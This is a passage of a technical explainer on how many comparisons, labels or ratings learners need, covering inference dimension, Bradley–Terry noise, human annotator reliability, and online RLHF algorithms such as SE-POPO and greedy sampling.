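| Random labels | (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) | 100 billion |
| Chosen labels | at least (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) | 1 billion |
| Random comparisons | at most d/ε | 1,000 |
| Chosen comparisons | at most d log₂²(1/ε) | 440 |

These values again drop constants and smaller logarithmic factors. For labels they also drop factors that depend on d, which can be large, so only their rough scale is meaningful. By the same estimate, an ordinary learner, which only has to be right 99% of the time, needs about 1,000 random labels or 66 chosen comparisons. Never making a mistake takes a hundred million times as many random labels, but only about seven times as many chosen comparisons.

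Hopkins, Kane and Lovett also ran simulations, with 500 trials for each setting and boundaries that only just touched the ball. In three dimensions, as the pool grew to 1,024 points, the number of questions grew exponentially more slowly with comparisons than with labels alone. With 256 points and comparisons, the number of questions rose nearly in proportion to the dimension. The simulated judge never made an error.

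### Average inference dimension

Inference dimension is infinite in three dimensions because of bad sets like the one with the five judges, but a learner that draws its points at random may almost never draw such a set. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett therefore consider the probability that, among k points drawn at random, no point's label follows from the answers about the others. They call a bound on this probability the average inference dimension.

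With labels alone, the probability falls roughly like 2^(−k log k) for points spread evenly over a convex shape. With comparisons, it falls roughly like 2^(−k²), ignoring factors that depend on d. Both are tiny for moderate k, but the learner needs every group of k points to be good, and a pool of N points has up to N^k, or 2^(k log₂ N), such groups.

With comparisons, k² exceeds k log₂ N once k passes log₂ N, which is about 20 for a million points. The learner can then treat the pool as if its inference dimension were small and use the same sampling procedure as before. With labels alone, k log k has to exceed k log₂ N. This happens only when k is as large as some power of N, which is too large to save much.

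The proof for comparisons discards the third of the points closest to the boundary and the third farthest from it. The points in the remaining third have a reasonable margin, so the earlier result about margins applies to them. For this argument to work, few points can lie far from the centre, and no thin strip can contain a large share of them.

The three-feature example badly violates these conditions. Its features grow about tenfold from one item to the next, so if we scale all the items down until the largest fits into a ball of ordinary size, nearly all the others crowd into a thin strip. The theorem also requires more points than features, so it doesn't cover the cookbook.

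It is less clear whether richer questions would help further. If questions about three points at a time could lower the probability to about 2^(−k³), a learner would need even fewer points per round. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett suggest "is x₁ closer to x₂ or to x₃?" as a candidate but leave the matter open.

### Comparing classes for one example

In all these results, a judge compares two items on one scale. People who train chatbots usually ask instead which of two answers better suits the same prompt. *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (Yona, Moran and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple version of this. Each example belongs to one of k classes, and the judge picks the better of two candidate classes for it. One motivating case is text summaries, where choosing between two drafts is easier than finding the best of many.

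When examples arrive at random, a learner that gets the judge's full ranking of the k classes for each example may need about as many examples as one that gets only the best class. The full ranking includes the answers to all k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, but Yona and colleagues prove that in the worst case both learners need on the order of k/ε examples, even for linear classifiers on a line.

The proof places a pair of classes around each of many spots on the line. Shifting one pair by a single step changes which class is best at that spot but leaves the rankings at all the other spots unchanged. The learner can therefore detect the shift only by drawing an example from that spot, and learning which class is best there is enough to reveal it. If examples from these spots are rare, the learner needs many draws to see each spot, whatever feedback comes with the examples.

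A learner that chooses its comparisons does better. The obvious method is to use an active learner that asks for the best class of an example, and to find that class by a knock-out tournament of k − 1 comparisons. This takes on the order of k² log(1/ε) comparisons in total. But when the examples lie on a line, each class borders on at most two others, so a learner can sort the classes by comparing them at the two outermost examples, then find each border by binary search. This takes only about k log(1/ε) comparisons, which is roughly 100 times fewer for 100 classes, ignoring logarithms.

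Yona and colleagues then tried a related method on QuickDraw, a collection of sketches in 345 categories, using a linear model in place of a human judge. They gave the learner a list of neighbouring pairs of classes in advance, and it queried only those pairs. It needed fewer comparisons than the tournament methods, but the gain was smaller with 15 features than with 5, because more classes are neighbours when there are more features.

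### Random pairs and chosen pairs

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study a learner that has only comparisons and no labels. Each option has m features between 0 and 1, and the judge's utility is a weighted sum of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The goal may be to predict the judge's future choices or to recover the weights.

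If the judge never errs, the standard bound for linear classifiers applies, and about (m + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons of random pairs are enough for prediction.

Recovering the weights from random pairs can be impossible. Suppose that in every pair, one answer is more accurate, clearer and shorter than the other. A judge who cares only about accuracy picks that answer, and so does a judge who cares only about brevity. However many of these pairs the learner sees, it can predict every choice without learning anything about the weights, so it can't predict which answer the judge would pick if one were more accurate and the other shorter.

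Letting the learner choose the pairs solves the problem, because it can force trade-offs. For example, it can offer an answer that is 0.2 better on accuracy and 0.1 worse on clarity than the alternative. If the judge prefers that answer, accuracy must have more than half the weight of clarity. The learner can adjust these amounts to run a binary search on each weight in turn. Ge and colleagues show that, for m features, on the order of m log(√m/ε) comparisons are enough to estimate the true weights to within a distance ε. For ten features and ε = 0.01, that is about 83 comparisons, ignoring constants.

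### How far this is from comparing AI outputs

Ge and colleagues see a link to RLHF, where developers often select the pairs that judges compare. But their binary search needs much finer control than selecting pairs does. For each question, the learner has to produce two answers whose features differ by exactly the right amounts, and those answers may not make sense to a reader. Ge and colleagues cite some success with artificial examples in text classification. Only experiments can show whether choosing pairs helps with language models.

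Assuming a linear objective is also generous. A reward model computes a weighted sum in its last layer, but the features come from a large neural network, and training often changes the network as well as the weights. Even if the features were fixed, there would be thousands of them. With 4,096 features and an error of 1%, the formula d log₂(1/ε) gives about 27,000 questions, and that assumes a judge who never errs and points with a well-behaved distribution. A developer with fewer comparisons than features is in the same position as the learner with the cookbook.

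Allowing more complicated objectives cannot improve the worst case. If the learner has to consider other objectives as well as every linear one, any set of items that defeats it in the linear case still defeats it when the answers are exact. The savings for linear objectives don't carry over in the same way, because the proofs rely on adding and subtracting the features of different items.

The assumption of a perfect judge is probably the biggest gap between theory and practice. A learner that treats every judgment as certain can draw many false conclusions from one mistake, and Hopkins, Kane and Lovett warn that small adversarial changes to the judgments could badly corrupt its inferences. But noise can also help. In the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, so even a pair in which one answer is better in every way provides some information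 about the weights.

Noisy answers still greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. Ge and colleagues adapt their binary search to noise by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula and reward gaps never exceed 1, so the judge gets even the clearest comparison right only 73% of the time. For m = 10 features and ε = 0.01, the search must settle near-ties that the judge gets right about 50.08% of the time. Their bound then rises from about 83 comparisons to more than a million, again with constants dropped. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula directly to the answers takes on the order of m/ε² comparisons, or 100,000, provided the pairs differ enough in every direction.

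## Can comparisons replace numerical ratings?

Comparisons can rank flats by price, but they don't show what each flat's price is, so a learner that has to predict prices usually needs some numerical ratings as well. In *Regression with Comparisons*, Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018) work out how few ratings are enough. With enough comparisons, the number of ratings needed no longer depends on how many features the items have, but the number of comparisons can be very large.

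### Ordering many items and rating a few

Their method uses n items, but only m of them get ratings:

1. Use comparisons to put all n items in order.
2. Collect ratings for m items picked at random.
3. Adjust these ratings as little as possible so that they never fall as the order rises. This is called isotonic regression. For example, ratings of 2, 5, 4 and 7 become 2, 4.5, 4.5 and 7.
4. Give each unrated item the adjusted rating of the nearest rated item below it.
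5. To score a new item, find the most similar of the n items and copy its value.

Each item has d features between 0 and 1, and the main assumption about the target objective is that similar items have similar scores. A rating is the true score plus random noise with a variance of 1. The error is the average squared difference between predicted and true scores. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, these are the smallest errors that any method can guarantee:

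| The learner has | Error |
| --- | --- |
| m ratings | m^(−2/(d+2)) |
| m ratings and the order of n items | m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/d) |

Without the order, a rating gives information only about items with similar features, and the number of neighbourhoods of similar items grows exponentially with d. The order puts all the items on one line, however many features they have, so each rating also limits the scores of the items above and below the rated one. The ratings-only formula gives the same exponent, 2/3, for a single feature.

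The second term, which comes from step 5, still depends on the number of features. The learner can score a new item well only if one of the n items resembles it, which requires a very large n when there are many features.

### The cost of the ordering in ten dimensions

With ten features and a target squared error of 0.01, which means a typical prediction is off by 0.1, a learner that uses only ratings needs about a trillion of them. If it also uses comparisons, 1,000 ratings are enough, but it has to sort 10 billion items, which takes about n log₂ n comparisons, or 330 billion.

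| Target error | Ratings without the order | Ratings with the order | Comparisons to find the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 32 | 1.7 million |
| 0.01 | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 330 billion |

These figures leave out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Both rows use far fewer ratings, but at an error of 0.1 the judge answers more questions in total than before. Even at 0.01, the total falls only by a factor of three. If the pairs were random instead of chosen, the second row would need on the order of n² comparisons, or 10²⁰.

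Replacing ratings with comparisons works better for a fixed list of items, because the learner can skip step 5 and the second error term disappears. For 10,000 answers and an error of 0.01, about 1,000 ratings and 130,000 comparisons should be enough. Averaging 100 ratings per answer would reach the same error with a million ratings.

The method can still work when a few comparisons are wrong. Xu and colleagues show that with four or more features, the error shrinks at the same rate if every comparison is right with probability above one half by some fixed margin. Real judges probably don't meet this condition when two items are nearly tied. If 1% of all pairs end up in the wrong order, the upper bound on the error rises by about √0.01 = 0.1, which is ten times the target in the example. The lower bound on this increase is only 0.01² = 0.0001, so the actual increase may be much smaller. As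 a safeguard, the learner can also fit the ratings without the order and keep whichever version better predicts a held-out set of ratings.

Learning a linear objective takes far fewer comparisons. The comparisons reveal the relative weights of the features, so the ratings only have to set the overall scale. With m ratings alone, the error is about d/m for d features. Adding n well-chosen comparisons from a perfect judge reduces it to roughly 1/m + e^(−n/d), if the items have a well-behaved distribution. For ten features and an error of 0.01, 100 ratings and about 46 comparisons can replace 1,000 ratings.

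Xu and colleagues tried both methods on Airbnb listings in Seattle, each described by ten features. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either estimated a listing's nightly price or picked the more expensive of two listings. For the same total working time, the ordering method predicted prices better than similar methods that used only the estimates. The linear method's error stopped falling after about 50 comparisons. That is close to the 46 in the example, but the match is partly luck because the example leaves out the constants.

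Whether comparisons save money depends on how much they cost relative to ratings. In a simulation with 50 features, the linear method beat using ratings alone only when a rating cost more than about three times as much as a chosen comparison, or five times as much as a random one.

### Rewards without any ratings

Wang, Liu and Jin use no ratings. This is possible because, as with the Bradley–Terry model, the judge's errors reveal the sizes of the gaps. Their method sits between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which tries out behaviours and needs a numerical reward for each.

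The method keeps every reward function that fits the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for some behaviour, the method checks what reward gap these functions give between that behaviour and a fixed reference behaviour. If they all give nearly the same gap, the method returns it as the reward without asking the judge. Otherwise, it has the judge compare the two behaviours many times, converts the share of wins into a gap, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

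The reinforcement-learning algorithm then needs no more trials than it would with real rewards, as long as it can tolerate small errors in them. The number of questions to the judge doesn't grow with the number of trials either. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

d² / (α² g²),

where d measures the complexity of the possible reward functions (roughly the number of unknown weights if they are linear), g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that links reward gaps to choice probabilities.

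"Little extra cost" therefore refers to the number of trials, and the judge may still have to make many comparisons. Take a problem with 100 situations, ten possible actions in each and ten steps per trial. Under the Bradley–Terry model α is at most 1/4, so the bounds come to at least 1,600 comparisons per trial, whereas ordinary rewards would be ten numbers per trial. Much of this comes from repeating the same comparisons. For d = 10, gaps of up to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 on each gap and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 130,000 repeats of a single comparison. Wang, Liu and Jin also adapt one reinforcement-learning algorithm to use preferences directly. It compares each new behaviour with the reference only once, and its number of questions grows with d instead of d³.

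The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The true reward function must be among the candidates at the start, and the learner must know the exact curve that maps reward gaps to probabilities. That curve must have some slope everywhere, which rules out a judge who never errs. Even then, α becomes very small when reward gaps are large. The repeated answers must also be independent. A person who sees the same pair twice will probably give the same answer, so in practice the repeats would have to come from different people who share one reward function.

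### Pairs made from ratings

Some developers already have numerical ratings but train their reward model on pairs of responses instead. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies when this helps. In its setting, each prompt has several responses, each with a numerical reward. A model can learn to predict either the rewards or the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

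Training on reward differences helps when something raises or lowers all the rewards for a prompt together, such as an easy question or a generous marker. Suppose a good response gets 11 and a bad one gets 10, and the learner must choose between two functions. Function A predicts 1 for the good response and 0 for the bad one, while function B predicts 10 for the good response and 11 for the bad one. Each of B's predictions is off by 1 and each of A's by 10, so training on scores selects B, which ranks the bad response higher. Training on differences selects A, because A correctly predicts that the good response scores 1 higher. More data of the same kind would not change either choice.

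Lee and colleagues assume that the reward is the sum of a part that one of the candidates matches exactly and an arbitrary shift that depends only on the prompt. For K candidates, their bounds on the squared error, after subtracting each prompt's average, are as follows (leaving out constants, and with L = log(K/δ)):

- Training on scores: 2ε + L × [(F² + FR)/Nₓ + σ²/N]
- Training on differences: L × [F²/Nₓ + (σ² + FR)/N]

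Here Nₓ is the number of prompts, N is the total number of responses, σ² is the noise in the rewards, F is the largest value any candidate predicts, R is the largest possible reward, and ε is the smallest average squared error any candidate achieves on the scores. In the example, ε is 1 however many responses the learner sees. Training on differences removes the ε term. It also divides FR by the number of responses instead of the number of prompts, which matters when the shifts make R much larger than F.

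These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that training on scores does worse. Lee and colleagues prove that it can by constructing a problem where, given enough prompts, the model trained on scores very probably picks worse responses, and the lower bound on its loss is proportional to R. On the same problem, the probability that training on differences leads to any loss falls exponentially with the number of prompts.

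With linear models, neither scores nor comparisons are always better to train on. Suppose that a response's reward is w times a single feature, which equals 1 for nearly all responses and 2 for a rare kind. Every score provides information about w. The difference between two ordinary responses is zero apart from noise, whatever w is, so comparisons provide information about w only when a prompt has responses of both kinds. If the model fits the rewards well and informative pairs are rare, training on scores is better.

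A simulation showed both effects. Without shifts, training on scores gave better decisions in every run where responses of both kinds could occur. When informative pairs were rare, increasing the shifts eventually reversed the result.

Lee and colleagues also fitted linear reward models to 1,000 prompts, using responses from a small Llama model. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, models trained on differences picked better responses for all three sources of rewards. With 512, training on differences reduced the average loss by 9.7% to 24%. The rewards came from other AI models, which can easily score hundreds of responses to one prompt, but few developers would pay people to score that many.

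The pairwise loss in these experiments uses differences between numerical ratings, so it includes how much two items differ. A judge's one-bit answer gives only which item is better. The results therefore support training on pairs, but not collecting comparisons instead of ratings.

### Do people compare more reliably than they rate?

Human ratings are too coarse for a developer to work out every comparison from them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators rate two chatbot responses on a five-point scale and then say which was better and by how much. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, reward models trained on preferences worked out from the ratings also performed worse than those trained on preferences the annotators gave directly.

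People also seem to judge differently when they see two items together. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares scores from 1 to 7 that annotators gave to pairs of responses with scores they gave to the same responses one at a time. When converted into rankings, the two sets of scores disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. The suggested explanation is that annotators pay attention to different qualities in the two cases.

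Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested reliability and speed in seven tasks on Mechanical Turk. Each task randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons before counting errors, so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, rating | Time, comparing | Time, rating |
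| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of product slogans | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

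The slogans and search results had no correct answers, so their figures measure how often participants disagreed with each other. Comparisons did better than ratings in every row, by 2 to 29 percentage points.

The evidence on speed is weaker than it looks, because the times are for a whole task and people who compare give only one answer for every two items. If each item appeared in only one pair, a single comparison took about as long as a rating, or longer, in five of the seven tasks. In the Airbnb experiment, a comparison took 64 seconds on average and a price estimate took 63. The comparisons were more accurate there too, with 31.3% wrong, against 41.3% of the comparisons worked out from the price estimates.

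Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee better final estimates, because a rating can contain more information than a comparison. Shah and colleagues estimated the true values separately from the answers of five people who compared and five who rated. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances, from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with ratings. The researchers had stretched both sets of estimates to the same known range, which gave the comparisons a scale they might not otherwise have had.

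In theory, the choice between comparisons and ratings depends on the noise and the spread of the true values, but not on the number of items or the budget. Shah and colleagues and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) both reach this result for normally distributed noise and large samples. With either kind of feedback, the error per item is proportional to the number of items divided by the number of answers, but the constants are very uncertain. The 2014 upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so they rarely show which to use in practice. Shah and colleagues sensibly recommend a small pilot using both kinds of question on items whose true values are known.

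A pilot should also measure time. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people as they judged whether words were positive or negative, and simulated how quickly an active learner would reach 75% accuracy:

| Question | Number needed | Time per answer | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 s | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 s | 51 minutes |
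| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 191 | 17.3 s | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduces the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%. It takes fewer than half as many questions as picking one word, but slightly more time.

For chatbot responses, the advantage of comparisons is less clear. In the HelpSteer2 data, the annotators' raw preferences had an agreement score of only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.88, above the 0.79 for helpfulness ratings, but only after the researchers removed outlying judgments and dropped pairs with widely split opinions or no clear winner.

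Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then trained reward models on both kinds of feedback about the same responses, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. A standard Bradley–Terry model, which used only the direction of each preference, scored 91.5%, and giving stronger preferences more weight raised this to 92.7%. Training on the ratings first and then on the weighted preferences gave 93.7%. The differences are small, but training on ratings improved the score even though the test consisted entirely of comparisons.

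## Why does a very clear preference reveal little about its size?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a learner estimates how much better one answer is than another from how often the judge picks the worse one. When the gap is large, the judge almost never does, so the learner has almost nothing to count. If a judge picks A over B a hundred times in a row, A is almost certainly better, and the learner can be 95% confident that the reward gap is at least 3.5. But the hundred choices set no upper limit on the gap.

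### The information in one comparison

Let Δ be the reward gap, and let p = σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ) be the chance that the better answer wins. When Δ rises slightly, p rises p(1 − p) times as much. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the result of one comparison has variance p(1 − p). The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an observation pins down an unknown number, is in this case the square of the slope divided by the variance:

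I(Δ) = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)).

After n independent comparisons, the estimate of Δ has a standard error of about 1/√(n × I(Δ)). The table shows how many comparisons it takes to reduce this error to 0.1, and how many it takes for a majority vote to get the order right 99% of the time.

| Gap Δ | Better answer wins | Fisher information | Comparisons to find the order | Comparisons to measure the gap |
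| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | no order to find | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 7 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 1 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 1 | 2.2 million |

When the reward gap Δ between two options is large, a few comparisons show which option is better, but measuring the gap takes many more. Each comparison gives about e^−Δ of information about a large gap, so each extra unit of reward multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same precision by about 2.7. A standard error of 0.1 requires roughly 100 upsets, in which the lower-reward option wins, and at a gap of 10 an upset occurs about once in every 22,000 comparisons.

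### Why a weak reference answer teaches little

The size of a gap matters when the learner judges two good answers by how they do against a third, weak one.

Suppose two answers are worth 9 and 10, and the judge only ever compares them with a reference answer worth 0. They win 99.988% and 99.995% of the time. In each round, the learner tests both against the reference, and if exactly one of them wins, that answer gets a point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer gets 73% of the points, which is exactly how often it would win a direct comparison. But only one round in 5,900 produces a point. The learner needs 23 points for the majority to be right 99% of the time:

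| Answers to tell apart | Direct comparisons | Comparisons with a reference worth 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 23 | 140 |
| 4 and 5 | 23 | 1,900 |
| 9 and 10 | 23 | 270,000 |

This matters in online RLHF, where developers keep collecting comparisons during training. The first answer in each pair usually comes from the current model. The second may come from the same model or from the reference model, the fine-tuned model that training started from. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, tried both on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model as the judge. After two rounds of training, both versions beat the reference model 87% of the time. But the average reward was −3.35 for the version trained with both answers from the current model and −4.09 for the version trained with one answer from the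 reference model.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a larger difference in average reward after three rounds with their own training method. The average rewards were 0.21 and −2.63, but the win rates were nearly the same, at 92.5% and 91.7%. Win rates against a weak opponent measure progress poorly for the same reason that such an opponent is a poor source of training data.

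Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that a weak reference model can hold a learner back for exponentially long. In their example, one answer is worth 0, and the other two are worth r and r − 2. The reference model nearly always gives the worthless answer, and both of the others keep beating it, so the learner assigns both the maximum reward. It then uses them equally often, even though a judge would prefer the better one 88% of the time. If the reference model gives the two good answers rarely enough, this lasts for up to e^r/2 rounds (about 11,000 for r = 10) with a probability of at least 1/64. The guaranteed loss is only 0.01 reward units per round, after accounting for the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

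### Bounds that grow exponentially with the range of rewards

Let Rmax be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Then the odds that judges prefer the best possible answer to the worst are e^Rmax. These odds can be very high for questions with only one correct answer. If judges pick the correct answer over a hopeless one 10,000 times out of 10,001, their rewards differ by 9.2.

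Comparisons give the learner win probabilities, which it has to convert into rewards. Chen and colleagues explain that the error in the reward is roughly the error in the win probability divided by the slope of the logistic curve. At a reward gap of 0, an error of 0.001 in the win probability becomes an error of 0.004 in the reward. At a gap of 10, the same formula gives an error of 22, which is larger than the gap.

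A guarantee must hold for the hardest pairs, so it contains the factor e^Rmax. The error in the win probabilities shrinks like 1/√T over T comparisons, so making up for that factor takes e^(2Rmax) times as many comparisons. For the same reason, raising the largest gap from 1 to 10 multiplies Wang, Liu and Jin's bound for learning without ratings by about 19 million.

### Climbing a ladder of answers

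The learner can avoid this factor by comparing answers that are close in quality. For example, if eleven answers are worth 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and the learner compares each one with the next, the better answer in each pair wins 73% of the time. With 41 comparisons per pair, or 410 in total, the learner has at least a 99% chance of identifying the better answer in all ten pairs. If the learner instead compared every answer with the worst one, telling the top two apart would alone take 270,000 comparisons.

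The ladder also helps to measure the full gap of 10, since the learner can add up the ten smaller gaps. Estimating the full gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 5,100 comparisons per step, or 51,000 in total, while comparing the two ends directly takes 2.2 million. For a ladder with Rmax steps, the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of Rmax, rather than exponentially as it does with direct comparison.

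The learner needs answers of intermediate quality, because it can't improve step by step if it has only terrible answers and excellent ones. A language model in training has to produce the answers for each new step itself.

### How SE-POPO works

Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm that does this, called SE-POPO (self-exploring preference-incentive online preference optimization). It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO works out the reward gap between two answers, y and y′, from how much training has changed their probabilities:

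r(y) − r(y′) = β [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))].

Here π(y) is the probability that the current model gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. SE-POPO then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the reference model as the first comparison policy, which is the model that supplies the second answer in every pair.
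2. Start training a fresh copy of the reference model.
3. For each prompt, draw one answer from the model in training and one from the comparison policy, and have the judge pick the better one.
4. Update the model to fit all the judge's choices in this interval, with a bonus for a high predicted chance of beating the comparison policy.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for T rounds. Then combine the models from all the rounds, by picking one of them at random whenever an answer is needed.
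6. Make this combination the new comparison policy and return to step 2. Stop after Rmax intervals, rounded up.

The bonus in step 4 encourages exploration. When several models fit the judge's choices about equally well, the bonus favours the one with the most optimistic prediction, so the learner tries answers that might be good. Earlier methods based this bonus on predicted rewards, but SE-POPO bases it on predicted win probabilities, which the learner can estimate without dividing by a tiny slope.

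### From win probabilities back to rewards

The analysis begins with preference regret, which in each round is the best answer's chance of beating the comparison policy minus the model's own answer's chance of doing so. Regardless of the reward range, the total over T rounds grows roughly like √(dT), where d is the number of features that determine the win probabilities.

Preference regret can still hide a large loss of reward if the comparison policy is weak, because good and excellent answers both beat it almost every time. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a lemma for the case where the comparison policy is already strong. Let y* be the best answer, y the model's answer and y′ the comparison policy's answer. If y is at most one reward unit better than y′, then

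r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 Rmax × [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The proof has three cases. Since y is at most one unit better than y′, it wins less than 75% of the time.

- If y* wins more than 80% of the time, the two win probabilities differ by at least 0.05. The right-hand side is then at least Rmax, and no loss of reward can be larger than that.
- If y wins less than 45% of the time, the difference is again at least 0.05, because y* wins at least half the time.
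- Otherwise, both probabilities lie between 45% and 80%. The logistic curve has a slope of more than 1/20 throughout this range, so the loss of reward is at most 20 times the difference.

SE-POPO still has to get a strong comparison policy from a weak one. When the policy is weak, the best answer beats it nearly every time, so a model with little preference regret must also beat it most of the time. An answer that wins more than 73% of its comparisons is more than one unit better. Each interval can therefore raise the comparison policy by about one unit until nearly all its answers are within one unit of the best, and the lemma then applies.

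The total number of comparisons needed for an average loss of at most ε is about

d × Rmax⁷ × log(N/δ) / ε²,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and the formula leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. In the proof, the error after T rounds contains a factor of Rmax³. One Rmax comes from the lemma, another from adding up errors over the intervals, and the third from the cost of an answer for which the comparison policy is still too weak. Removing this error takes Rmax⁶ times as many rounds per interval, and there are Rmax intervals.

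Ignoring constants, Rmax⁷ is smaller than e^(2Rmax) once Rmax exceeds about 6.6, or odds of more than 700 to 1. At Rmax = 10 it is about 50 times smaller, but at Rmax = 5 it is 3.5 times as large. The bound also assumes that win probabilities are a weighted sum of known features, although Chen and colleagues extend it to other cases with a more general measure of complexity. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that rewards are a weighted sum, and their bound on preference regret still contains a factor exponential in the largest reward gap. Avoiding the exponential therefore seems to depend partly on how one models the judge.

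### What the experiments tested

Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with DPO and with XPO, an earlier method that uses a reward-based bonus. All three started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained for three rounds. In all but the last two rows, the reward model that judged the training data was also the judge.

| Measure | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate on prompts like those in training | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
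| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO came first in every row, mostly by small margins. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with error bars, the three win rates in the first row were 72.5%, 72.9% and 73.2%, each with an uncertainty of more than 0.5 points. The gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 was larger than the uncertainties, with SE-POPO at 40.1% and DPO at 36.1%, and uncertainties of 0.7 and 0.6 points. On nine academic tests, SE-POPO did best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

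These experiments provide little evidence about the theorem. In the version of SE-POPO that Chen and colleagues trained, both answers came from the current model, not from a comparison policy replaced at intervals. DPO and XPO drew their answers in the same way, and the bonus was zero in the third round, so SE-POPO differed from DPO only by the bonus in the first two rounds. None of the experiments varied the range of rewards, so they can't show whether the number of comparisons grows exponentially with it.

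### Which exponential factors remain?

A learner can also need exponentially many comparisons because it never tries the best answer. Li and Yan give an example for VPO, an optimistic method that draws both answers from the current model. One answer is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. If the first pair leaves out the best answer, the optimism bonus can push the model away from it. VPO then has at least a 16% chance of failing to draw it for e^(Rmax/β)/2 rounds. That is about 11,000 rounds for rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, even though the logistic curve is steep over that whole range.

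Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner doesn't need the optimistic bonus. Their greedy learner fits a reward function to the comparisons so far and uses the policy that is best for that function under the usual penalty. It compares one answer from this policy with one from the reference model. Its total regret after T rounds grows only like log T, and a learner with a fixed dataset needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². This is possible because, under the penalty, a small error in the rewards causes a loss proportional to the square of that error.

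Wu and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the slope of the logistic curve at or above 0.197 and avoids the problem of large gaps. But their bounds contain a factor exponential in η = 1/β. The penalty keeps the best policy's probability for any answer within a factor of e^η of the reference model's. A weaker penalty (larger η) allows policies that favour answers the reference model rarely gives, and the fixed data may contain few such answers.

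For a fixed set of comparisons, the bound is 6η e^(2η+1) × C log(N/δ)/ε, where C measures how well the data cover the reference model's answers. The factor 6η e^(2η+1) is about 120 at η = 1 and 79 billion at η = 10. Li and Yan cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values of β for InstructGPT. These correspond to an η of 50 to 100, which makes the bound too large to be useful. In simulations with η = 1 and six possible answers, the greedy learner did about as well as optimistic ones, with slightly more regret.

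A successor paper, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026), requires the learner only to identify the best answer to each prompt, not to find the right probability for every answer. The number of comparisons needed then falls from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε), as one would expect if order is easier to learn than size. In a simulation with six answers, the greedy learner's choices were almost always right well before round 100.

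Kang's theorem requires the best answer to beat every other by some minimum gap under every candidate reward function. The online version still contains powers of e^(2ηB), where B is the largest reward in absolute value. The version for a fixed set of comparisons has no such factor, but it depends on how much worse a wrong reward function fits the data than the true one. The theorem only guarantees that this difference is above zero. The difference could be exponentially small when gaps are large, because the logistic curve is so flat at large gaps.

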